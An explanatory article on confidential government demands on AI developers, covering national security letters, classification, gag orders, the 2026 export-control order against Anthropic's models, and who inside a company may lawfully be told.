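# Confidential government demands on AI developers and what staff, boards and the public may be told

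## What confidential government demands are and who they reach inside an AI company

A confidential government demand is an order or request from officials that a company must keep private, or that officials expect it to keep private. Telephone companies, banks and email providers have received such demands for decades, and developers of large AI models now receive them too. A government can want more from an AI developer than from a telephone company, because the developer holds its users' private conversations and also builds a technology that officials want to use, inspect and sometimes hold back.

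Some of these demands are compelled, meaning that a legal power backs them and a company that refuses faces punishment or a court case. Others are informal requests, in which officials cite no legal power, though a company that refuses may still lose contracts or goodwill. Whether a company can refuse a demand is separate from whether it can talk about it. For example, a company might be free to turn down a request it heard in a secret briefing but break the law by describing the briefing. A company might also be free to announce an order that it has to obey.

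### What governments ask for

The most familiar confidential demands are for customer records. In the United States, the FBI can send a company a national security letter, which demands certain customer records without a judge's approval and usually forbids the company to reveal that it received the letter. An AI developer's records might show who opened an account and when. With stronger legal powers, the government can also obtain what the person typed.

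Officials also want access to models before release. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let the government test theirs, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyberattack and cyberdefense capabilities pass a threshold set by the government. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners". The order expressly does not create mandatory licensing.

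An agency that uses a model may want it to refuse fewer requests. For example, developers train their public models not to help people break into computers, but a military cyber unit may want that help.

The government may also want a model or a discovery held back. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) counts two such cases in the summer of 2026: a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and an export control order that shut down Anthropic's leading models for nineteen days. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic spying service, occasionally slows unreleased models. By this account, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and asked developers to pause research that could help break encryption. The agency disputes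 the reports that it requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

AI companies also provide service on secret networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes one such deployment, and Google also has a classified contract. Sometimes the public learns who the customer is only through leaks. Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, while the NSA's parent, the Defense Department, was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Axios reported that it was unclear how the NSA was using the model.

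### Four reasons for silence

A company may keep quiet about a demand because a gag order, classification or a contract term requires it to, or because it chooses to. Several of these reasons can apply to the same demand.

A gag order is a legal ban on revealing that a demand arrived or what it contained. The ban for national security letters is in the federal criminal code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A senior FBI official must certify that, without the ban, one of four harms "may result": danger to national security, interference with a criminal, counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation, interference with diplomatic relations, or danger to a person's life or physical safety. Certifying that harm "may" result is a fairly low standard, and the official who does so works for the agency seeking the records.

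Classification attaches to information, whether or not anyone has made a demand. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of December 2009, which the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces, lays down the rules. Only an official with written authority can classify something in the first instance. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. It must concern one of a list of subjects, among them weapons, intelligence methods, cryptology and the weaknesses of important systems. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The expected damage fixes the level: "Confidential" for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage, "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. (The lowest level is a source of muddle, since most papers that a company stamps "confidential"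 have nothing to do with it.)

Because of the ownership condition, officials cannot use this order to classify what an AI developer's researchers find with the company's own money and machines just because the findings alarm them, though nuclear weapons data fall under a separate statute. But what officials tell the company can be classified. Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills, so a developer's model may have a government test score that most of the developer's employees are not allowed to see.

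A person must meet three conditions to see classified information: an agency must find them eligible (commonly called a clearance), they must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they must have a need-to-know. The 2009 order defines need-to-know as a finding within the executive branch that someone requires the specific information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". Seniority gives no right of access, so a chief executive without a clearance may not see the material. Even a cleared engineer on one project has no right to read about another. The word "governmental" complicates company oversight, because a director who wants to check that the company keeps its published promises has a corporate reason for asking, which an agency may or may not accept as governmental.

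Officials and contractors can face penalties for disclosure, whether deliberate or negligent. The order lists reprimand, suspension and loss of access, and criminal law can also apply.

A confidentiality term in a contract binds a company because the company agreed to it. An agency buying a service may require the seller not to discuss it, and a testing agreement may do the same. Executive Order 14409 makes government access to models subject to "nondisclosure requirements", though in context the phrase may be meant at least partly to protect developers, whose unreleased models would be on government machines. Who owes confidentiality to whom depends on the actual agreement. A company that breaks such a term risks a lawsuit or the loss of the contract, whereas someone who breaks a gag order or leaks a secret may face prosecution.

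The remaining reason for secrecy is choice. A company may keep quiet to stay on good terms with officials, to avoid frightening customers or to hide from competitors what its models can do. Governments also choose secrecy. The benchmarks and thresholds of the 2026 framework are classified, but the framework itself is neither classified nor public, as Constantin found in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Officials decided not to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the executive order did not require them to publish it.

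Gag orders, classification and contract terms bind the company, but its managers can drop its own preference for quiet whenever they like. Staff find these four reasons for secrecy hard to tell apart. When a manager tells an engineer "we can't talk about this", any of the four could be the reason, and the manager may be repeating what someone else said. A single meeting about the 2026 framework, for example, could touch on classified thresholds, contractual terms of access and a plan that is merely unpublished. Classified documents carry markings that show the level, the classifier, the reason and which portions are secret, but someone who is given the instruction in conversation doesn't see them.

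### The people involved

A demand usually reaches one or two people first, often a lawyer or an executive with a clearance. Everyone else depends on them.

| Person or group | Usual part in a decision | What they cannot do if nobody tells them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Commits the company | Weigh the demand against the company's public promises |
| General counsel, the company's chief lawyer | Tests the demand against the law | Contest it before colleagues comply |
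| Cleared staff, whom a government has approved to see secrets | Carry out classified work | Judge the purpose of a project when they know only their own task |
| Safety team | Tests models for dangerous behavior | Test an altered version that they do not know exists |
| Directors | Supervise the executives | Ask the real reason that a release slipped |
| Ordinary staff | Build, sell and explain the product | Object to the work, or spot a false public statement |
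| Outside evaluators | Test models independently | Know whether the government runs the version they tested |

The U.S. Code lets the recipient of a national security letter tell only the people needed to comply with it, a lawyer who can advise on the request, and anyone else the FBI permits. Everyone who is told then falls under the same ban on disclosure. The law doesn't list directors or safety researchers separately, so they may be told only if complying requires their help or the FBI agrees.

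A company doing classified work has some room to negotiate who sees it. OpenAI says that under its agreement, cleared engineers will work with the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". This lets people concerned with model behavior see the model in use, which is a real improvement over leaving the job to sales and engineering. But access rules still bar those researchers from describing what they see to uncleared colleagues, quite possibly including their own managers.

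The government also has power over outside evaluators, who might otherwise offer a way round a company's internal silence. As a result, an evaluator may know a great deal but have nobody independent to tell. Senator Budd's office, in its *CAISI Letter* (2026), reads Executive Order 14409 as letting the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the president signed the order, the administration told the Commerce Department's AI testing center to stop publishing its assessments. By November, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press reporting carried by PBS News in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

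### What must not, must and may be said

Whoever handles a demand must work out what the company is forbidden to say, what it is required to say, and what it may choose to say.

The rules on disclosure depend on who is being told. A gag order that forbids a press release still allows a call to a lawyer. A company may have a duty to inform its board, its investors or a regulator, but not the public. Some duties require telling the government. If a contractor's employee produces something in agency work that seems to need classification, the 2009 order requires that person to protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

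A company can decide whether to disclose anything that the law neither forbids nor requires it to disclose. Cautious people tend to treat some of these permitted disclosures as forbidden, because a wrong disclosure is more likely to end a career than a needless silence. For example, a company that attended the White House's August 2026 meetings on the framework may not publish the classified thresholds. Whether it may describe the rest depends on what it signed. If it signed nothing that restricts this, its silence is a decision that somebody at the company made and can explain.

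### The dispute over secrecy

The preamble to the 2009 order states that democratic principles require that Americans know what their government does, but that national defense has always required keeping some things confidential.

The case for secrecy is clearest in investigations. A suspect who learns that the FBI has asked for account records can destroy evidence, warn others or run. An intelligence source who is exposed can be killed. Secrecy can also matter for dangerous findings, because a rival who hears that a method works learns where to look. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the developers' code-breaking research. Publishing such work could do irreversible harm, whatever one thinks of the officials involved.

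But secrecy also affects the people whose job is to object. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know how the government vets models. Axios pointed out that this left other companies, researchers, policymakers and US allies guessing. De Mooy objects that without published criteria, a review depends on relationships and often on politics, and a developer cannot challenge a decision it does not understand. Hospitals, banks and universities that build on a model can lose access to it overnight without learning why.

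Officials also classify too much. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 to address the problem, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, forbids classifying anything to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. It also directs people with authorized access to challenge markings they think improper, and provides for protection from retribution and an appeals panel. These rules are good, but only people the government has already given access can use the challenge procedure, and they are few and depend on the same government for their clearances.

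Outsiders can go to court, with mixed results. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical findings should stay classified, but argues that secrecy should not cover the existence, length or outcome of a review. There is precedent for this, since the US government has long published the encryption strengths and hardware speeds that trigger export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified. This distinction looks workable for reviews of commercial models, because a company reveals nothing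 to a spy by saying it is under review. It fits other demands less well. When the government demands records about one suspect, the suspect must not learn that the demand exists. And if it asks developers to stop work on one narrow problem, knowledge of the request hints that somebody was close to solving it.

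## Working out what kind of demand it is and whether it requires silence

A confidential demand can arrive as a phone call, a visit from two agents or a letter from a cabinet secretary, and how alarming it sounds is a poor guide to its legal force. Before the company decides whom to tell, somebody, usually in the general counsel's office, has to establish what it has received. A sensible order of work is:

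1. Ask for the demand in writing. Officials who hold a legal power can nearly always produce a document. Some may start orally: under the export regulations, officials can tell a company over the phone that it needs a license, but they must send written notice within two working days. Until the paper arrives, the lawyer should note who called, when, and what words they used.
2. Find the power that the document cites, down to the section number, and check that it is still in force. Section 702 surveillance and most of the Defense Production Act lapse unless Congress renews them.
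3. Check that the power covers this company and this act. A power over communications providers may not reach a firm that only sells a coding tool, and a power over exports may not reach a service that runs entirely on American servers.
4. Find the source of any silence, meaning a sentence that forbids disclosure and the law behind it. A heading such as "sensitive" is not enough.
5. Write down the deadlines and the routes of challenge. The date for complying, the date for objecting and the date on which a gag comes up for review may all differ.

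In the meantime, the lawyer has good reason to tell very few people, since nobody can take back a disclosure. But this precaution should last only hours or a few days, and the lawyer should decide at the start when it will end. Otherwise colleagues will come to treat it as a legal ban.

### What each instrument can compel

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it can compel | Does it silence the company? | Who may review it |
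|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Certain customer records, without the content of messages | Usually | A federal district court |
| Subpoena or warrant with a gag order | A prosecutor (subpoena) or a judge (warrant) | Records and documents; with a warrant, also what users typed | Yes, for as long as the gag order lasts | The court that supervises the case |
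| Section 702 directive | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence | Help in collecting the messages of foreigners abroad | Yes | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits mostly in secret |
| Is-informed letter | The Commerce Department | A license before specified exports or transfers | Not by itself | Commerce itself; courts on narrow grounds |
| Defense Production Act order | The President, or an agency acting for the President | Priority for orders that national defense needs | Not by itself, though details may be classified | The agency that runs the program; federal courts |
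| Defense Production Act survey | Usually the Commerce Department | Answers and records | Not by itself | Federal courts |
| Classified contract | The agency buying the service | Whatever the company agreed to supply | Yes, about the classified parts | The contracting officer, then an appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Informal request | Any official | Nothing | No, unless a secrecy duty already applies | Nobody, as a matter of course |

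For an AI developer, the most worrying demands are for its model's weights or for a changed version of the model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Retraining changes those numbers, for example so that the model stops refusing certain requests.

A national security letter cannot be used to demand a model, because the communications statute lists only a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records. A developer could also argue that a chatbot is not a communications service, because the user is writing to a machine. That argument weakens if the product also carries messages between people, as many office tools do.

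A grand jury subpoena is broader, because prosecutors can use it to demand a company's own files as evidence. In a case about stolen weights, prosecutors might want a copy for comparison, and the company would ask a judge to narrow the demand as unreasonable or oppressive. Federal grand jury secrecy does not usually bind a witness who is subpoenaed, so the company could talk about the subpoena unless there was a separate gag order.

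It is doubtful that a court could order retraining to help with a search. In the nearest precedent, from 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI break into an attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and a judge in Brooklyn refused to order similar help in another case. The Justice Department then found another way into the attacker's phone and dropped its demand, which left the question open.

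A Section 702 directive requires a provider to give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect a foreign target's messages. An AI developer might have to build a channel that copies certain chats to the government. The power does not cover retraining a model so that a military unit gets fewer refusals, because retraining does not collect anyone's messages.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the government power over the model itself. It lets the President require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and to fill them first, with criminal penalties for willful refusal. In February 2026, by Anthropic's account, the Defense Department threatened to use the act to make the company remove safeguards from its models. Ordering a service that a developer already sells, and requiring the developer to serve the government before other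 customers, would be an ordinary use of the act. The government's power to order model weights is more doubtful if the developer has never sold them, because Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform.

Retraining invites the same objection. The government could reply that developers already adapt models for official customers, so producing a version with fewer refusals only varies a service they already provide. That reply has some force, especially against a developer that has done custom work for agencies. Nobody tested the point in court because the department put Anthropic on a national security blacklist instead.

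The act also lets officials demand information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this power to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the statutory power does not depend on it. Officials could use a survey to ask how a company guards its weights, and might even claim a right to inspect the premises, but inspecting a model is very different from taking it. The act's confidentiality rule restricts what the government may publish from the company's answers, and leaves the company free to describe the questions.

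An is-informed letter can only forbid unlicensed transfers. Commerce cannot use one to order a developer to hand over weights or retrain a model, although a company may offer changes to get its product back on sale. A classified contract could provide for either step because the company agrees to its terms. Officials cannot compel either step through an informal request.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

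In an is-informed letter, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tells a company that it needs a license for something it could previously export without one. The name comes from export regulations that let the bureau "inform" a company of this requirement, which applies at once and without public rulemaking. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications.

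Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, but it adds safeguards against hacking. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards, and on June 12 officials contacted Anthropic.

The administration began with a request. An official said that it had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, likewise said that officials had asked the company to fix the flaw or pull the model and that it refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White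 House to shut down* (2026). Fortune's account seems to put this ultimatum before the letter, whereas *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, treats the 90 minutes as the time allowed for obeying the order. If Fortune's sequence is right, the 90-minute deadline was attached to a request that Anthropic was legally free to refuse.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic must apply for an "individually-validated license" before transferring either model to any country or to any foreign person, wherever located (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Anthropic could not reliably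 sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but offered no facts to show it. News Times's report that he gave no basis for the restrictions is therefore compatible with Dawn's report that he feared foreign military intelligence.

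The powers fit the order poorly in several respects. The military intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, but Lutnick's ban covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice steps the 2018 act requires for identifying an emerging technology.

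The biggest doubt is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Inside the United States, the regulations treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce's own 2016 rule says potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on its website. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power.

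Commerce could respond with two arguments. The first is that access leaks some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. But the regulations exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule even though skilled people can reverse engineer it, and Harvard Law Review argues that distillation should be treated the same way. Rozenshtein raises the second argument, that some of the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions that help someone build a cyberweapon. This argument is stronger, but it would support controlling dangerous answers, while Lutnick's letter targeted the models as a whole.

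Anthropic might have had a legal argument for keeping the chatbot running. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all" (an API lets other software call a model). But Lutnick's purpose was clear. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him by phone that the company couldn't offer the model, Lutnick answered "That's the point", according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic would have won if a court had reached the merits, but thinks it would have been reckless to keep serving the model based on a clever reading of the letter.

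That judgment seems right. A company that relies on a narrow reading and turns out to be wrong faces prosecution. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the ordinary statute under which courts review agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the order violates the Constitution or falls entirely outside Commerce's legal authority. A company that doubts whether a power covers the conduct in question therefore has reason to object in writing and perhaps to sue, but only rarely to carry on as before. Anthropic complied, said publicly that it disagreed, and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, did sue, and asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to throw the order out (The Next Web, 2026).

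### What happened to Anthropic's staff

The ban applied inside the company's offices. A researcher in San Francisco on a work visa counted as a foreign person, while a colleague with permanent residence did not. Rozenshtein observed that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

Commerce's legal case was also strongest here. Staff who work directly with the weights probably do receive the technology, so a company that could contest the ban on chatbot users would have a much weaker case for letting a foreign engineer keep working on the model's internals. The company also couldn't have carried out this part of the order quietly, because someone has to tell managers whose access to remove, and the people who lose it will ask why.

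In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies that used the models find out which foreign nationals could reach them, including through internal tools that call the models automatically, and keep records of when access stopped. A developer needs the same records because it may later have to prove that it complied on time.

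On June 26 Lutnick wrote again and dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5, the version built for the public, stayed in place for four more days. During that time, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5.

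On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, which may be why De Mooy counts 19 days. His letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company had promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it said blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the detailed terms of those commitments remain undisclosed, and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

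A company in this position has replaced an order with a set of promises that are themselves backed by an order. Its lawyers should apply the same five steps to the promises, because the promises may have their own deadlines and confidentiality terms.

### Reading too much into a demand

People who hear about a demand secondhand tend to make it sound more binding and more secret than it is. A common error is to treat a request as an order. Mayer Brown records that on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer, OpenAI, said it was releasing its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners "at the government's request". A manager there who told staff that the government had ordered a delay would have been wrong. The error matters because staff who think the government ordered the delay have no reason to ask who at the company agreed to it and why.

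Officials can deliberately blur the line between a request and an order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau can restrict a model's spread if its developer skips the voluntary route in the President's executive order, S&P Global reported. A company may sensibly give way to that threat. Even thezvi, who considered the technical case against Fable 5 absurd, argued that Anthropic should have taken the model down when officials first asked. But giving way before an order exists is a business decision, for which somebody at the company should answer, and a court has nothing to set aside.

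The other common error is to assume that a company that receives a private letter is barred from disclosing it. Harvard Law Review calls the June 12 document a "secret letter" and describes is-informed notices as confidential. That fairly describes how Commerce sends them, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the recipient must keep them secret. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the fullest published summary of the letter, covers the legal powers, the kinds of transfer, the website for license applications, the penalties and how long the requirement lasts. It mentions no ban on disclosure, and neither do the News Times, Dawn or Mayer Brown accounts.

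Anthropic acted as if nothing required it to stay silent. The same evening, it published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which gave the time of receipt, the scope of the ban, its effect on foreign employees and the company's objections. A US official confirmed within a day that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Reuters saw a leaked copy on June 15, and Bloomberg published the text on June 16. Commerce kept negotiating throughout, and its terms for lifting the controls included no penalty for the statement.

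Another recipient, the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August 2022 that the government had informed it of a new license requirement for its most advanced chips. Spencer Fane's lawyers now advise customers to make AI vendors promise prompt notice of any is-informed letter, which would make little sense if the law forbade vendors to mention one. A future letter could still contain a confidentiality clause, or the briefing that comes with it could include classified details, so the lawyer still has to check for both.

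Working out what kind of demand it is requires reading the document, because outsiders who had not seen this one got it wrong. Before the letter was published, Just Security correctly guessed the statute but described the "is informed" power over weapons of mass destruction, when Lutnick had used the one over military intelligence. In Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch*, a lawyer wrote that Anthropic had received only verbal notice and that there was no written order. But Anthropic's statement had mentioned the letter on the first day, and its complaint was that it had received only verbal evidence of the security flaw. An engineer who learns of a demand from a colleague's summary can make the same kind of mistake.

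## Handling a records demand that comes with a gag order

Once a company's lawyer establishes that a document is a national security letter, two sections of the federal criminal code (Title 18 of the U.S. Code) cover most of the remaining questions. Section 2709, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, governs what the FBI can demand from a communications company and whom the company may tell. Section 3511, *Judicial review of requests for information*, governs how to contest the letter.

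The FBI issued 8,865 national security letters in 2025, down from 10,854 the year before, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. One letter can ask about several accounts, and the 2025 letters contained 29,203 requests in total. The Justice Department (2026) told Congress that about 21,500 of these requests sought more than basic subscriber details and concerned 1,962 US persons (mostly citizens and permanent residents) and 3,819 other people. The totals include letters to banks and credit agencies under other statutes, and the government doesn't report how many letters went to AI developers.

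### Checking the letter against the statute

Section 2709 applies to a "wire or electronic communication service provider", and no published ruling appears to settle whether the developer of a chatbot that only answers its user counts as one. The section's gag binds only a provider that receives a request under the section, so a company the section doesn't cover isn't bound by the gag. A lawyer who believes a company isn't covered should make that argument to a judge, because the company risks prosecution if it tests the argument by disclosing the demand.

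The FBI must base the request on a term that identifies a particular person, entity, telephone number or account. It could ask an AI developer to identify the owner of a specific account, but not everyone who had asked the chatbot about nerve agents.

The section is inconsistent about which records the FBI can get. Its opening sentence requires providers to hand over "electronic communication transactional records", which might include logs of who contacted whom and when. But the passage that authorizes the FBI's requests lists only basic account details and toll billing records. In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the FBI that this list is exhaustive. The FBI kept using the broader phrase. Courthouse News quotes it from one of the 11 redacted letters that Google published in 2016 and 2017. A developer that receives a letter with this wording can reasonably hand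 over the listed records and ask the FBI to justify any request for more, such as the time of every login.

The official who signs the demand must rank at least as high as a deputy assistant director at FBI headquarters or the special agent in charge of a field office. That official must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. If the investigation concerns a US person, it cannot rest solely on activity that the First Amendment protects, such as attending a protest. The gag requires a separate certification that disclosure may cause one of the harms listed in the statute, and the FBI must also notify the recipient of the right to go to court. If that certification or the notice is missing, the statute does not prohibit the recipient from disclosing the demand.

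Ignoring a letter is not itself a crime. The Attorney General has to ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defies the court is in contempt. Breaking the gag is more dangerous, because someone who knows about the gag and discloses the letter to obstruct an investigation can go to prison for up to five years.

### Who inside the company may know

The gag order allows disclosure of the letter only to people needed to comply with it, lawyers, and others the FBI approves. Anyone who tells them about the letter must warn them that the gag now binds them too. The gag has no exception for people who change jobs, so an engineer who retrieves the records and then moves to a competitor must still stay silent.

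The FBI may ask for the names of employees whom the company has told, or plans to tell, about the letter in order to comply, and of anyone else who learns of it with the FBI's permission. It may not demand the names of lawyers. Congress presumably wanted recipients to be able to get legal advice without revealing that they were preparing a legal challenge.

Directors usually don't fit any of these groups. A company can look up an account holder's name without help from its board, so it doesn't need directors in order to comply. A director who is a lawyer doesn't qualify just by being one, because the exception is for getting legal advice about the request, and that director is on the board to supervise management.

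The statute's text implies that telling directors about the letter counts as disclosure. Congress wrote an exception for the people needed to comply, most of whom are employees, and it would have had no reason to do so if conversations inside the company didn't count. A general counsel might still argue that the recipient is the company and directors act for it, so telling them discloses nothing to anyone. That argument is stronger when the board must approve a lawsuit over the letter, but even then it is safer to ask the FBI for permission to tell one or two directors, and to record the answer.

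A safety team has an even weaker claim to be told, because a demand for somebody's account details has nothing to do with how a model behaves. But if the records are in the safety team's database of accounts flagged for misuse, the company may need a member of the team to retrieve them. It may tell that person, but not the rest of the team.

Before any letter arrives, the board can still adopt a rule that the general counsel will ask for court review of every gag order, or of any that meets certain conditions. The directors will then have made the decision themselves, even though they may never hear of the cases in which the general counsel applies it.

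### Contesting the gag

A company can challenge the demand for records, the gag or both. To challenge the demand, it petitions a federal district court, which can set the request aside if complying would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". It can also petition to challenge the gag, but it is easier to notify the government that it wants a court to review the gag. The government then has 30 days to apply for a court order. The gag stays in force while the case is pending.

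The government must give the court specific facts, and the judge must uphold the gag if there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms. That standard is easy for the government to meet. The judge can also read the government's evidence in private, so the company may have to answer arguments it cannot see. Still, the notice requires little more than a letter from the company, and it forces officials to explain to a judge why they want the gag.

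In the table's example, an invented AI company, Tern, receives a letter about one user. The FBI opened its investigation of the user on September 1, 2026.

| Date | What happens | The rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | An agent delivers the letter to Tern's general counsel | The gag takes effect at once |
| January 12 | The general counsel calls an outside lawyer | The FBI cannot demand the lawyer's name |
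| January 13 | The general counsel tells one engineer, who finds the records | The general counsel must warn the engineer about the gag |
| January 15 | The general counsel asks to tell the chair of the board; the FBI refuses | Only the FBI can widen the circle |
| January 25 | The government receives Tern's notice asking for court review | The 30 days begin |
| February 1 | Tern hands over the user's name, address and length of service, as the letter asks | Contesting the gag does not suspend the demand |
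| February 24 | The government applies for a court order on the last permitted day | The gag continues during the case |
| May 10 | A judge upholds the gag | The judge should rule "expeditiously", but has no fixed deadline |
| September 1, 2029 | The FBI reviews the gag and keeps it | The investigation is three years old |
| March 3, 2031 | The FBI closes the investigation, reviews the gag again and lifts it | The end of an investigation prompts a review |

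Tern may now tell the user about the demand, more than four years after it handed over the records. It also needs to tell the engineer that the gag has ended, so someone must have kept a list of who knew. If the government had missed the February deadline, Tern should have stayed silent and had its lawyer ask the court to lift the gag, because Congress did not specify what happens when the deadline is missed.

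### How the courts changed the law

The notice procedure exists because one recipient sued. In 2004 Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter ordering him to tell "no person" about it. According to PBS's *Gag Order Gone, Secrets of a National Security Letter are Revealed*, Merrill was the first person to challenge such a letter's constitutionality in court. Because of the gag, he had to sue as John Doe.

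Judge Victor Marrero ruled for him that September in *Doe v. Ashcroft*. Marrero reasoned that an ordinary recipient would think they had to obey the letter, and the evidence suggested that nobody had ever challenged one. So in practice the FBI was taking records without any check by a judge, which violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Marrero also found that the gag violated the First Amendment because it applied to every letter, forever, with no way to lift it, though he accepted that secrecy could be justified in particular cases.

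Congress changed the law in March 2006 while the government's appeal was pending. The amended law let recipients consult a lawyer and petition a court, and it limited the gag to cases in which an official certified a risk. But the recipient still had to start the lawsuit. If certain senior officials certified that disclosure would endanger national security or diplomatic relations, the judge had to treat the certification as conclusive unless the officials had acted in bad faith.

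The federal appeals court in New York rejected both arrangements in *Doe v. Mukasey* in 2008. It drew on a Supreme Court film censorship case that had put the burden of going to court on the censor. The same reasoning applies to national security letters. A company that receives one has little to gain from suing over somebody else's records, so if the gag lasts until the recipient sues, most gags will last forever. The court preserved the statute by reading it to require the government to seek court approval once a recipient objects, and to show a good reason to expect harm. It struck down the rule that made officials' certifications conclusive.

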